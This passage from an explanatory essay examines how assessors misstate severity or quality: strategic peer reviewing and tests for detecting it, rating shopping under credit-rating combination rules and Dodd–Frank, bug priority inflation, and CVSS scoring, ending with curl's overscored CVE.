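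The experimenters varied how they paid this money. In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed sum, so reviewers lost nothing when others succeeded. In the competitive condition, the artists whose images were displayed split the reward, so each rejection left more for those artists.

When reviewers were competing, many marked down images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed with one another less, and strategic reviews became more common over time. Personal grudges are an unlikely explanation, since reviewers didn't know whose image they were scoring. General strictness doesn't explain the pattern either, because it would have lowered scores in every exhibition.

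To see how this affected which images were accepted, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings of them from 620 online workers with no stake in the game. Reviewers rejected more images under competition, but the images they accepted were no better on average, because they also rejected more good work. Competition also made the images more varied and innovative.

The game may have given reviewers a different incentive from a conference with a fixed number of places, where a rejected rival frees a place. In the *Source code for the nodeGame game Art Exbition Game*, the names of the 2016 treatments begin with "threshold", which suggests that an image had to reach a set score rather than beat the others. If so, getting a rival rejected increased the reward for success without making success more likely.

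The experiment is good evidence that competition can cause people to mark down rivals, but much weaker evidence of how often scientists do so. Scientists have far more to gain than participants in the game, though they may also be more reluctant to reject months of somebody's work than a drawing.

### A test for strategic rankings

Comparing reviewers' scores with those of people who have no stake can reveal manipulation, but careful reviewers can defeat this check by marking some papers down and others up so that their scores look normal overall. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) therefore presents a test for reviewers who submit rankings, since they all have to fill the same positions, from first to last.

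Rankings also make manipulation harder to plan. When an organiser compares mean scores, reviewers who care only about their own position do best by giving every rival the lowest score. In a ranking, they have to put somebody first, and the best choice depends on the quality of their own work. Stelmakh and colleagues use this dependence to detect manipulation, since honest reviewers ignore their own work when they rank other people's.

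Suppose Ana ranks four works and her own finishes 7th. The test replaces her ranking with each of the 24 possible orderings of those four works, keeps everyone else's ranking the same, and calculates the average position her work would have taken. If that average is 8.5, her actual ranking helped her by 1.5 places compared with a random one. The test adds up these gains for all the reviewers.

Honest reviewers can gain from their own rankings by luck, so a positive total doesn't prove manipulation. The test randomly shuffles who wrote which work, never assigning reviewers a work they reviewed, and recalculates the total for each shuffle. If reviewers are honest, their rankings don't depend on which works are theirs, so the real total should look like the shuffled ones. The test flags possible manipulation if the real total is among the largest 5%.

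Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the organiser assigns works to reviewers at random and honest errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. The test applies to the whole group, so it can't identify individual cheats.

To try it out, they set up a game and told 55 students in a graduate AI course to manipulate their rankings, because they expected many students to be honest in real grading, where cheating is wrong. Each student played one of 20 contestants with values from 1 to 20, learned the values of four rivals and ranked them. In the first four rounds, the other contestants were programs that ranked honestly. In the fifth, the students played against one another.

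In the first round, half of the students whose strategies the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which brings no gain on average. By the fourth round, after feedback and a hint, 96% ranked the rivals furthest from their own value first and the closest last. For example, a student with a value of 10 who faces rivals worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12. The student is well ahead of the 2 and well behind the 16, so loses little by ranking them high. If scientists reason in the same way, they will mostly mark down papers about as good as their own.

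Stelmakh and colleagues then drew 1,000 groups of 20 from the 55 students and ran the test on each. The table gives the share of groups in which the test detected manipulation. The first version of the test measured each student's gain as if all the other students had ranked honestly. The second used only the rankings the students submitted.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
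| With honest rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The second version often did no better than the 5% expected by chance. The test detects only manipulation that works, and a trick that succeeds against honest opponents may fail when everyone uses it. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the 9% in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of rivals, and the first version did better in their simulations of 1,000 other assignments.

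A conference with only its ordinary reviews would have to use the weaker version, though it could combine several years of data. Finding no manipulation this way would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers are honest.

### How much evidence comes from real reviewing?

Much of the evidence that academics mark down their competitors comes from artificial settings. The participants in the art game drew pictures for small payments, and Stelmakh and colleagues told their students to manipulate. Thurner and Hanel (2011), which researchers often cite alongside these experiments, is a computer simulation. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites it for the claim that even a small number of selfish reviewers can drastically lower scientific standards. But because the modellers made the referees selfish, the simulation can show how much harm such referees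 would do, not how common they are.

Xu and colleagues also quote a 2008 comment by John Langford, who called academia "inherently adversarial" and described reviewers who care more about rejecting a competitor than about research quality. He added that a number of people shared this view. Such comments show that researchers suspect one another, but an author whose paper was rejected has an obvious reason to suspect the reviewer.

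*Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US National Science Foundation briefly tried a method meant to prevent strategic reviews of research proposals. This too is stronger evidence that the funder was concerned about manipulation than that reviewers manipulated their reviews.

Other research suggests that reviewers may also understate faults when leniency earns them favours. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University played a game in which they solved problems and reviewed one another's solutions. Under open review, each solution a player accepted raised by 2% the chance that their own next solution would be accepted, a result that was only just statistically significant. Under closed review, accepting more solutions brought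 no detectable benefit.

Recent work on real conferences has documented kinds of manipulation other than a lone reviewer marking down a rival. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who created fake reviewer profiles to influence how papers were evaluated. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) deals with reviewers who work together.

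Data from a real conference can also be uninformative if the answers don't affect any decisions. In 2023, the machine learning conference ICML asked authors to rank their own submissions, hoping to use the rankings to correct review scores. The rankings did not affect acceptance that year, and *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the experiment, acknowledges the concern that authors may behave differently once their rankings do.

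### Other reasons for a harsh review

A harsh review of a rival's paper may be sincere. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), a commentary on the ICML experiment, points out that scores depend on each reviewer's experience and scoring habits. A strict reviewer gives everyone low scores, so researchers can allow for strictness by comparing each reviewer's scores for rivals with the same reviewer's scores for other authors.

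Haste is another possible cause. Balietti notes that reviewers are unpaid and fit reviews around teaching and their own research. Someone who skims a paper may miss what is good about it. Miscalibrated reviewers may read carefully but overestimate how much a missing experiment matters. Both errors can get a good paper rejected, but neither should affect rivals' papers more than others.

Taste is harder to separate from rivalry. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that academic review rewards work that follows prevailing assumptions. A reviewer who has spent years on one method may sincerely think a paper using another is badly flawed, and may also be competing with its authors for the same grants. Expertise is also hard to separate from rivalry, because a close competitor may be the person best able to find a paper's mistakes. If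 reviewers were harsher on papers close to their own work, the reason could be rivalry, taste or expertise.

Reviewers' tastes could also distort the ranking test's results, because the test assumes that honest errors are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated one violation of this assumption, in which reviewers whose own work is better also review more accurately, and false alarms stayed within the 5% limit. That result doesn't show whether false alarms would stay within the limit if reviewers sincerely preferred work that resembled their own.

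A better study would compare how the same people review when they have a paper in the competition and when they don't. Even this would not be conclusive, since Stelmakh and colleagues warn that reviewers with nothing at stake may rank differently for reasons other than manipulation, such as putting in less effort.

### Separating reviewers from their own competition

An organiser can remove much of the incentive without knowing how many reviewers act on it. The usual method is to *partition* the reviewers and papers, which means dividing them into groups so that people's reviews cannot affect the fate of their own work. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to conferences, where papers have several authors and authors submit several papers. It has five steps:

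1. Link every reviewer to the papers they wrote. Co-authors, their other co-authors and so on form a cluster together with all their papers.
2. Divide the clusters into two groups of similar size, A and B, without splitting any cluster.
3. Have reviewers in A review only papers from B, and reviewers in B review only papers from A.
4. Combine the reviews separately for each group of papers, which gives two rankings.
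5. Merge the two rankings in a pattern that depends only on the sizes of the groups. If they are equal, papers from A and B alternate.

Suppose Ana is in group A. Her reviews can change the order of group B's papers, but not which places in the final ranking those papers fill as a group. Reviewers in B decide the order of A's papers, including hers. She can still lower a rival's paper in group B, but doing so doesn't move her own. Xu and colleagues call this strategy-proof, though the guarantee differs from the one in Moulin's theorem. Their guarantee prevents Ana from moving her own paper but gives her no positive reason to report what she believes.

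Merging the rankings in a fixed pattern introduces some error, because one group may happen to contain better papers. If an organiser randomly splits 911 papers into two nearly equal groups and ranks each group perfectly, a paper that belongs in the middle of the overall ranking will typically finish about 15 places away. This matters mainly to papers near the cut-off. Xu and colleagues prove that the largest error is likely to grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of papers, so it shrinks as a share of the total as a conference grows.

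The method fails if shared papers connect too many authors, since a single huge cluster cannot be split. Xu and colleagues checked this with data from ICLR, another machine learning conference. In 2017 it received 489 papers from 1,417 authors, who formed 253 clusters. The largest contained 133 papers, which was small enough for the clusters to be divided into two balanced groups. Barring the 50 most connected authors from reviewing would have cut the largest cluster to 18 papers, although those authors may also be among the most experienced reviewers.

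### The cost in expertise

The main drawback of a partition is that it rules out some of the best-qualified reviewers, because a specialist may be in the same group as the paper they would judge best. To measure the loss, researchers give each reviewer-paper pair a *similarity score* from 0 to 1, based on how closely the paper's text matches the reviewer's own publications. For ICLR 2018, Xu and colleagues found that the partition lowered the average similarity of the assigned pairs from 0.0880 to 0.0782, about 11%. The average for all possible pairs was about 0.03, so reviewers were still much better matched than they would have been by chance.

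Dhull and colleagues tried to reduce the loss in similarity by considering expertise when they chose the groups. On the same conference's data, their method lost 11.7% of the best achievable similarity, while assigning clusters to groups at random lost 16.8%. When they excluded from reviewing the 53 authors who had more than three papers, the loss fell to 8.9%. The groups also became more even, differing by one paper instead of 109. Both analyses treated all authors as potential reviewers because the real reviewers' names were not available.

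The loss could be much larger elsewhere. In a simpler setting where everyone writes one paper and each paper gets *k* reviewers, Dhull and colleagues prove that no two-group method can guarantee more than (*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1) of the best achievable similarity. With three reviewers per paper, that limit is 4/7, or about 57%.

In the same setting, using more groups can avoid the loss completely. In the best assignment, Ana reviews *k* people's papers and *k* people review hers, so at most 2*k* people must be outside her group. With 2*k* + 1 groups, an organiser can always separate everyone from the people they review and the people who review them, and keep the best assignment. Three reviewers per paper would require seven groups. But the organiser then has to choose papers separately within seven smaller sets, which makes it more likely that a group with unusually strong papers will have some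 rejected that deserved a place.

Matching text is only a rough measure of expertise, so an 11% fall in similarity doesn't mean that reviews become 11% worse. A partition may also reduce effort. Stelmakh and colleagues cite evidence that people work less hard on reviews that cannot affect their own results. Whether a partition is worthwhile therefore depends on how much manipulation it would prevent, which their test was meant to help organisers estimate. The case for it is strongest in small competitions, where each review has more influence on the reviewer's own chances, provided enough qualified reviewers remain in the other group.

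A partition also doesn't remove every reason to mark down a rival. Balietti describes science as a winner-take-all contest in which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit. A reviewer racing the authors to a result can still gain from a rejection, because the delay gives the reviewer time to publish first. Balietti suggests longer-term funding, which would make each publication less urgent.

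## What happened when rules fixed how credit ratings are combined?

Credit rating agencies grade bonds from AAA (very safe) down to D (in default), and three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the US market. Companies that borrow money by selling bonds, known as issuers, choose which agencies rate them, whereas academic authors rarely choose their reviewers. Since the 1970s the agencies have charged mainly issuers rather than the investors who use the grades. A good grade means low severity, so issuers want the agencies to understate it.

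Bonds graded BBB− or better are "investment grade", and bonds graded BB+ or worse are "high yield", or junk. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) concluded in *Tiebreaker* that issuers pay for several grades mainly because of regulation. They report that a US life insurer had to hold more than three times as much reserve capital against a BB bond as against a BBB bond, and that the charters of many pension and mutual funds limit how much junk they can own. Institutions with such restrictions held about 60% of US corporate bonds.

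### The published rules

The agencies often disagree, so regulators need a way to combine their grades. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international standard for bank capital, assigns each grade a risk weight. A worse grade can mean a higher weight, which requires the bank to have more capital. If there are two grades, the bank uses the weight for the worse one. If there are three or more, it uses the weight for the second best.

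US state insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its rule, as Bongaerts and colleagues quote it, takes the worse of two grades, as the Basel rule does, but the second worst of three or more (the second best from 2004 to 2007). The two rules both give the middle of three grades, but they can differ when there are four. If two agencies give A− and two give BBB+, the Basel rule gives A− and the NAIC rule gives BBB+.

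In 2008 US bank regulators proposed a stricter rule, which would have used the worst grade however many there were. The three rules give issuers very different reasons to seek another opinion:

| Rule | A second grade can only | A third grade can only | A fourth grade can only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Hurt | Help | Help |
| NAIC from 2007 | Hurt | Help | Hurt |
| 2008 proposal | Hurt | Hurt | Hurt |

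"Hurt" and "help" include leaving the result unchanged. Issuers still buy a second rating, partly because several regulations bar institutions from holding bonds with only one.

With a fixed panel, all three rules would be strategy-proof, like the median. But Moulin's theorem assumes a fixed number of reviewers, and here the issuer can see two grades before deciding whether to seek a third. The Basel Committee forbids banks that hold bonds to "cherry-pick" among agencies' grades, but this ban doesn't restrain the companies that issue the bonds.

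### When a third grade is worth buying

Suppose Moody's rates a bond BBB− and S&P rates it BB+. When there are two ratings, the worse one counts, so the bond is junk. If the issuer pays Fitch for a third rating, the middle one counts. The bond becomes investment grade if Fitch rates it BBB− or better. If Fitch rates it BB+ or worse, the bond is still junk, and the issuer has lost only the fee. When the first two ratings are both investment grade or both junk, a third cannot change the bond's status.

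The option to buy a third grade is valuable to an issuer even if every agency is honest. If each agency independently has a 50% chance of placing a borderline bond above the line, two grades make it investment grade 25% of the time, because both must be above the line. Buying a third grade after every split raises this to 50%. Three compulsory grades give the same chance, since the third matters only after a split. So the option doesn't by itself make the result more lenient than an ordinary median of three. The danger comes from the issuer choosing who gives the third grade, or hiding it if it is low.

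Bongaerts and colleagues looked for this behaviour among US corporate bonds that had grades from both Moody's and S&P between 2000 and 2008. About two-thirds of their quarterly observations also had a Fitch grade, so they treated Fitch as the optional third reviewer. When only one of the first two agencies rated a bond investment grade, a bond without a Fitch grade was about twice as likely to get one. Disagreement elsewhere on the scale didn't have this effect. Issuers were also no more likely to go to Fitch when stock analysts disagreed about their earnings, though one would expect them to be if they were buying the grade to reassure uncertain investors.

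When the other agencies split over whether a bond was investment grade or junk, its yield (the return investors demand) was about 0.41 percentage points lower if Fitch rated it investment grade than if Fitch rated it junk. On a bond of 500 million dollars, that difference is worth about 2 million dollars a year. For bonds away from the line between investment grade and junk, a new Fitch rating had no detectable effect on yields.

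Investors seem to have paid for the classification rather than for Fitch's opinion. Fitch's grades also predicted default least accurately. On a scale where 0% is random and 100% is perfect, they scored 71.8%, against 77.9% for Moody's and 76.5% for S&P. The grades that broke ties did not significantly improve the predictions.

One weakness of this evidence is that issuers decide when to seek a Fitch rating. A company might do so just when its prospects are changing, and Bongaerts and colleagues could control only for the differences they could measure. Splits at the line also made up only 3.2% of the observations in their yield sample.

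### The Lehman rule change

A better test would change the rule for combining grades without changing the grades themselves, and a 2005 change to a set of bond indices came close to this. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, published the indices, which fund managers used as benchmarks. Since October 2003 it had classified bonds by the lower of their Moody's and S&P grades. On 24 January 2005 it announced that from 1 July it would use the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch grades. Official regulation stayed the same, and the announcement contained no news about any issuer.

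Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, followed 57 bonds that the new rule moved from junk to investment grade. Their yields, relative to those of similar bonds, fell by 0.21 percentage points between two weeks before the announcement and the day it was made, and by a total of 0.64 points by the time the rule took effect. This total drop was roughly equal to the difference in yield between BBB− and BBB+ bonds. Insurance companies and investment-grade funds bought unusually large amounts of the relabelled bonds.

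Of the 57 bonds, 23 were too small to enter the investment-grade index. They gained too, and the difference from the larger bonds was not statistically significant, so index funds can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that active managers also used Lehman's label as a guide to what they could safely buy.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Ten trading days after the announcement, the estimated fall in yields had shrunk to 0.08 points and was no longer statistically significant. It grew again around the time agencies downgraded General Motors and Ford, which unsettled the whole corporate bond market. I have more confidence in the evidence that the label mattered than in the figure of 0.64.

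<br>

Nearly all the grades that changed under the new rule went up. Of 8,767 bonds, 3,108 rose by at least one notch, or step on the scale, and 26 fell. As the table above shows, if a bond already had two grades, a third could raise its combined grade but not lower it. The 26 that fell had a grade from only one of Moody's and S&P, so Fitch's became their second.

The timing is also suspicious. General Motors was close to losing its investment grade from S&P, and Fitch rated it higher. A company that close to the cutoff can gain as much from a rule change as from a better rating. Chen and colleagues quote a press report that Lehman had noticed investors were nervous about General Motors when it brought the decision forward.

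Fitch Ratings now uses the difference between the rules to sell its services. Its marketing material uses June 2025 data on the top 100 US corporate issuers to compare the lower of the S&P and Moody's grades with the median of those two and Fitch's own. The median differs by one or two notches for 25% of the issuers.

### Three sources of understated severity

A grade can be too favourable even if no agency is biased. Suppose each agency is right a third of the time, one notch too generous a third of the time, and one notch too harsh a third of the time. An issuer who privately collects three grades and publishes only the best will get, on average, two-thirds of a notch more than the bond deserves. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed a theory of this kind in 2009. Honest agencies disagree more about complex assets, so an issuer gains more by picking among their grades.

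Taking the worse of two grades is a good defence against an issuer that collects grades privately and publishes only the best. If the issuer has three grades and must publish two, it will publish the best two. The worse of those is the middle grade, which is right on average. The defence weakens as the issuer tries more agencies. With four private grades, the second best is about 0.3 notches too generous on average.

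An issuer can also choose an agency because its standards are known to be looser. Fitch's grades were on average more favourable than Moody's or S&P's for the same bond in the same quarter. In Chen and colleagues' data, Fitch graded only 4% of its bonds lower than both other agencies did, which is hard to explain without looser standards. It graded 67% higher than the lower of the other two grades, but this is weak evidence on its own, because an equally strict third agency would often do the same.

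The agency may instead relax its standards to win or keep a client. Bongaerts and colleagues found that when Moody's and S&P disagreed, a new Fitch rating improved the bond's regulatory classification about 65% of the time on average, but about 85% of the time when the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the investment-grade line. This is a hint that Fitch may have relaxed its standards when its rating mattered most, or that issuers may have gone to Fitch mainly when they had reason to expect a favorable rating.

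In a 2011 study, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found clearer evidence of agencies pleasing clients. As Fitch won a larger share of the market, Moody's and S&P gave more favourable and less informative grades. Nearly all large US corporate bonds had grades from both Moody's and S&P anyway, so shopping can't easily explain this, and the two agencies must have changed how they graded.

John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang (2013) reached a similar conclusion about collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into slices of different risk. Slices with an AAA from both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than slices with an AAA from only one of them. If shopping were the only problem, the slices with one AAA should have defaulted more often, since the other agency may have refused to give them that grade. The agencies had also adjusted their grades upwards when a competitor's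 assumptions were more lenient.

Making issuers disclose every grade they request would reveal when they had picked one that was mistakenly high, but it would not stop an agency from giving every client a generous grade.

### When leniency became more expensive

Many highly graded mortgage products defaulted in 2007 and 2008, and Congress responded with the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010. The act made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to penalise them. In practice, an agency that rates a bond investment grade shortly before it defaults may end up in court, but hardly anyone sues over a junk grade for a company that survives. The act therefore strengthened the agencies' blame motive.

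Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that after the act agencies gave lower grades and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The study covers 26,625 grading decisions on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding financial companies. Dimitrov and colleagues expected the strongest effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share, because Moody's and S&P had more future income to protect there.

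| Change after Dodd–Frank | All industries | Industries with the smallest Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |

The first two rows control for the issuers' finances and other measured characteristics. Without those adjustments, the average grade *improved* by 0.7 notches and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, because companies were recovering from the recession. The claim is therefore that grades improved less than the companies did, and it is only as reliable as the statistical model of what grade each company deserved.

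Dimitrov and colleagues also define "false warning" broadly, as any junk grade for a bond that does not default within a year. Most junk bonds survive much longer than that, and a BB+ grade is hardly a prediction of default within twelve months, so a "false warning" is not necessarily a mistaken rating. The first two rows are therefore close to a single finding, that agencies used junk grades more readily. Extending the period to two years gave similar results but does not remove the problem.

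The third row is separate evidence because it is based on how investors reacted. If agencies downgrade partly to protect themselves, a downgrade is weaker evidence about the issuer, and investors should respond less. Share prices showed the same pattern, falling 2.46% on average around a downgrade before the act and 1.25% after it. The bond market's reaction to upgrades barely changed.

Later research conflicts with this part. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, examined 1,180 downgrades from January 2003 to May 2014 and separated the financial crisis from the years before it. For issuers that were simple to assess, bond prices fell 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more around downgrades after Dodd–Frank than they had before the crisis. There was no significant change for complex issuers, such as those with many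 business segments.

The choice of baseline probably explains some of the conflict. Jankowitsch and colleagues found the strongest price reactions during the crisis, and the "before" period in Dimitrov and colleagues' study includes the crisis. If reactions then fell from that peak, downgrades could seem to have become less informative even if they were more informative than in normal times. But the baseline may not explain everything, because Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions in robustness tests, and the contrast they found between industries is harder to explain this way.

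Other studies mostly suggest that agencies became more cautious, but don't settle whether they became too cautious. Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. According to the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, S&P's grades were lower than Egan-Jones's after the act. If Egan-Jones's grades were accurate, S&P had become too harsh, but its lower grades could also have corrected earlier leniency.

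Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants*, found that companies' financial fundamentals explained their credit ratings better after the act. They had predicted this because an agency can defend a rating more easily if it rests on figures that others can verify. Such a rating may be more accurate, or it may leave out a well-founded suspicion that an analyst can't prove.

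Huang, Svec and Wu (2019) report in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information* that companies became less likely to seek a third credit rating after the Dodd–Frank Act, and that third ratings had a much weaker effect on the market. The act also told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, so a third rating that broke a tie had less regulatory effect. But insurers continued to use ratings to calculate their capital, and Jankowitsch and colleagues found that downgrades became more informative mainly for bonds that insurers and mutual funds owned little of.

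### What applies to other panels

A software team can give its product manager the same option an issuer has, even if no one pays for the reports. Suppose the worse of two severity reports decides whether a release goes ahead, but the manager may ask for a third report and use the middle one. If the third reviewer comes next on a fixed rota and their report always counts, the team makes the same release decisions as it would with three compulsory reports, with less work. If the manager picks the reviewer or can quietly drop an unwelcome report, the median no longer protects the team.

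The 2008 proposal to use the worst grade would remove the option, but it would also lead the party under review to ask for as few reviews as possible, since an extra review could lower its grade but never raise it. The rule is therefore safer where somebody else sets the number of reviewers.

Pressure to please the client depends much more on who chooses and pays the assessor than on how the reports are combined. An assessor hired by the product team may lose the next contract by finding a fault, whereas a referee assigned by a journal loses no income for doing so. No formula for combining reports can remove this pressure if all the available assessors want the same client's business.

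US insurance regulators have moved towards checking agency grades themselves. According to minutes from the NAIC's *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force* (2023), the industry objected to a plan to stop accepting these grades for a whole class of investments, and the regulators then drafted a procedure for challenging individual grades. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* reports that an NAIC committee approved such a procedure in August 2024, with a planned start on 1 January 2026. Like the Dodd–Frank penalties, the procedure targets only leniency, allowing staff to set aside a grade they consider much too optimistic.

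One-sided penalties can make any reviewer overcautious. But rating agencies had paying clients who pulled them towards leniency, so some of the added caution may have corrected an existing bias. Reviewers with no client to please don't have that bias, so the same penalty could lead them to exaggerate severity.

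## Do people who report software bugs overstate their severity?

Most software testers have no client to please, but they want developers to fix the bugs they find. Teams record bugs in a tracking system, where the person who reports a bug usually also labels its urgency. In JIRA, a widely used system, the labels run from Trivial through Minor, Major and Critical to Blocker. Developers normally start with the highest labels, so this is a form of top-K selection, where K is the number of bugs the team has time to fix. A tester who labels a Minor bug Critical moves it ahead of other people's bugs.

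Software engineers call overstating a bug's importance *priority inflation*. Priority differs slightly from severity. A misspelt company name on a home page, for example, has high priority but low severity. The two usually go together, and a reporter can gain by exaggerating either.

Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues (2020), in *The Assessor's Dilemma*, asked 152 software engineers how often they saw wrong labels on their projects.

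| | Frequently | Occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated priorities | 25% | 64% |
| Understated priorities | 15% | 65% |

The figures for "occasionally" are almost identical, as one would expect if people simply find bugs hard to label and err in both directions. The gap between 25% and 15% is better evidence of strategy, but it is modest, and the researchers surveyed engineers who were easy to reach. We also can't tell from the answers what share of labels is wrong, because an engineer may remember one wrongly labeled Blocker for years. Half of those who answered thought wrong labels had little effect on their daily work, while 31% thought the effect was significant.

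Records of real bug labels show little sign that anyone corrects inflated ones. *Bug Priority Change* (2024) examined 32 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects and found that only 8.3% of bugs ever had their priority changed, so at most 8.3% had an inflated priority corrected. Perhaps few labels were inflated, or perhaps developers ignored the labels and saw no point in correcting them.

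### Testing the incentive by simulation

Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues wanted to know how testers would label bugs once they had all learned which labels benefit them most. They extracted labelling strategies from the records of 42,620 Apache issues and simulated a team in which reporters find bugs, label them according to one of seven strategies and compete for developers' time. A reporter's payoff depended on how many of their bugs the developers fixed and on the priority of those bugs. The researchers ran the simulation for different combinations of strategies to estimate the payoffs and look for Nash equilibria.

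| Who checks the label | What reporters do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Inflate |
| A gatekeeper who catches 50% of false labels | Inflate |
| A gatekeeper who catches 90% of false labels | Inflate |
| A gatekeeper who catches all of them | Several equilibria |
| The developer who fixes the bug, with a 20% reputation penalty | Report honestly |

A gatekeeper is a separate team that sets priorities before the developers start work. Catching even 90% of false labels is a weak deterrent, because a reporter who is caught loses nothing. Suppose Ana labels a Minor bug Critical. Nine times out of ten the gatekeeper changes it back to Minor, which leaves her where an honest label would have, and one time in ten her bug moves up the queue. With a gatekeeper that catches every false label, her label has no effect, which probably explains why the simulation had several equilibria in that case.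 The extra team also slowed development.

In the researchers' own remedy, *assessor-throttling*, there is no gatekeeper, and the developer who fixes a bug also labels it after seeing what was wrong. If the two labels differ, the reporter loses reputation, and the team considers reputation as well as priority when it decides what to fix next. Ana's false Critical may still gain her one place in the queue, but it will hold back her later reports. Each penalty is 20%, so if they compound, three false labels will roughly halve her reputation. With this penalty, the only equilibrium was for everyone to be honest. The simulated team resolved 97% of its high-priority tasks, which was 69% better than when it relied on the reporters' labels.

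Only the survey answers and the Apache records come from real teams. The equilibria, the failure of gatekeepers and the success of the penalty are all simulated. Real testers may behave differently, because people do not always find the best strategy, as the laboratory experiments on averaging showed, and testers may also care what their colleagues think of them. The simulation is convincing evidence that correcting false labels is a weak deterrent if reporters lose nothing by trying, but it can't show that 20% is the right penalty for a real team.

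The remedy also assumes that developers judge priority fairly. A developer who wants fewer urgent tasks could downgrade honest labels, and a simple penalty for disagreement would punish a tester's honest mistake as heavily as a lie. Rewards based on stated probabilities can allow more room for honest uncertainty. Losing a reputation matters only to someone who will report again under the same name, which we can reasonably assume of a company's testers but not of strangers on the internet.

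### A severity formula anyone can calculate

Outsiders report many of the security flaws in widely used software. The usual scale for rating these flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). An evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, and a published formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above count as Critical.

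When a flaw affects only the component that contains it, the formula in version 3.1 is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

The first part measures harm. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The second part measures how easy the attack is. *V* is 0.85 if the attacker can attack from anywhere on a network and 0.55 if the attacker needs local access to the machine. *X* is higher when the attack is simple, *P* when it needs no account, and *U* when it needs no help from a user. The result is 0 if there is no harm. Otherwise, evaluators cap it at 10 and round it up to one decimal place.

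A reporter can use an online calculator to see which answer would raise the score most. For example, a flaw that does high damage of all three kinds and is easy to exploit, but only by someone with local access, scores 8.4, or High. If the reporter claims that an attack could come over the network, the score rises to 9.8, or Critical. Changing that one answer is enough to change the rating because the score was already near the threshold.

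It would be hard to prove that this reporter was lying, because evaluators with nothing to gain from a high score also rate flaws inconsistently. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. Their answers were inconsistent on where an attack can come from, whether a user has to take part, and whether the damage spreads to other components. About 30% of them had never read the CVSS documentation.

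Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from before. That figure may make the ratings seem less consistent than they were, because each participant rated four flaws. If each rating had a 25% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one. Even 25% is high for one person judging the same flaw twice, so a single rating one level too high is poor evidence of exaggeration. A pattern of errors that all favour the reporter would be much better evidence. Most participants (85%) considered CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful.

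### A 9.8 for a harmless bug

Official scores can also be far too high when nobody has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The best-documented case involves curl, a free program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, wrote in *The pressure*, a May 2026 post, that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

In 2019 a user reported a bug in the curl option that sets how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. If someone asked for an extremely long delay, the number became too large for the program to store, and curl retried much sooner than requested. Stenberg decided this was a bug but not a security problem, and fixed it that September. Four years later he learned that somebody had obtained an entry for it in CVE, the public list of known security flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which scores the entries, had given it 9.8. He objected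 in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), and the database's staff soon revised their answers.

| Question | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where can an attack come from? | The network | The machine itself |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | Yes, a basic one |
| Damage to confidentiality | High | None |
| Damage to integrity | High | None |
| Damage to availability | High | Low |
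| **Score** | **9.8** | **3.3** |

Between the first set of answers and the second, the formula's value for harm fell from 5.87 to 1.41, and its value for ease of attack fell from 3.89 to 1.83. Most of the drop in the score therefore came from harm. Correcting only the three answers about harm would have lowered the score to 5.3.

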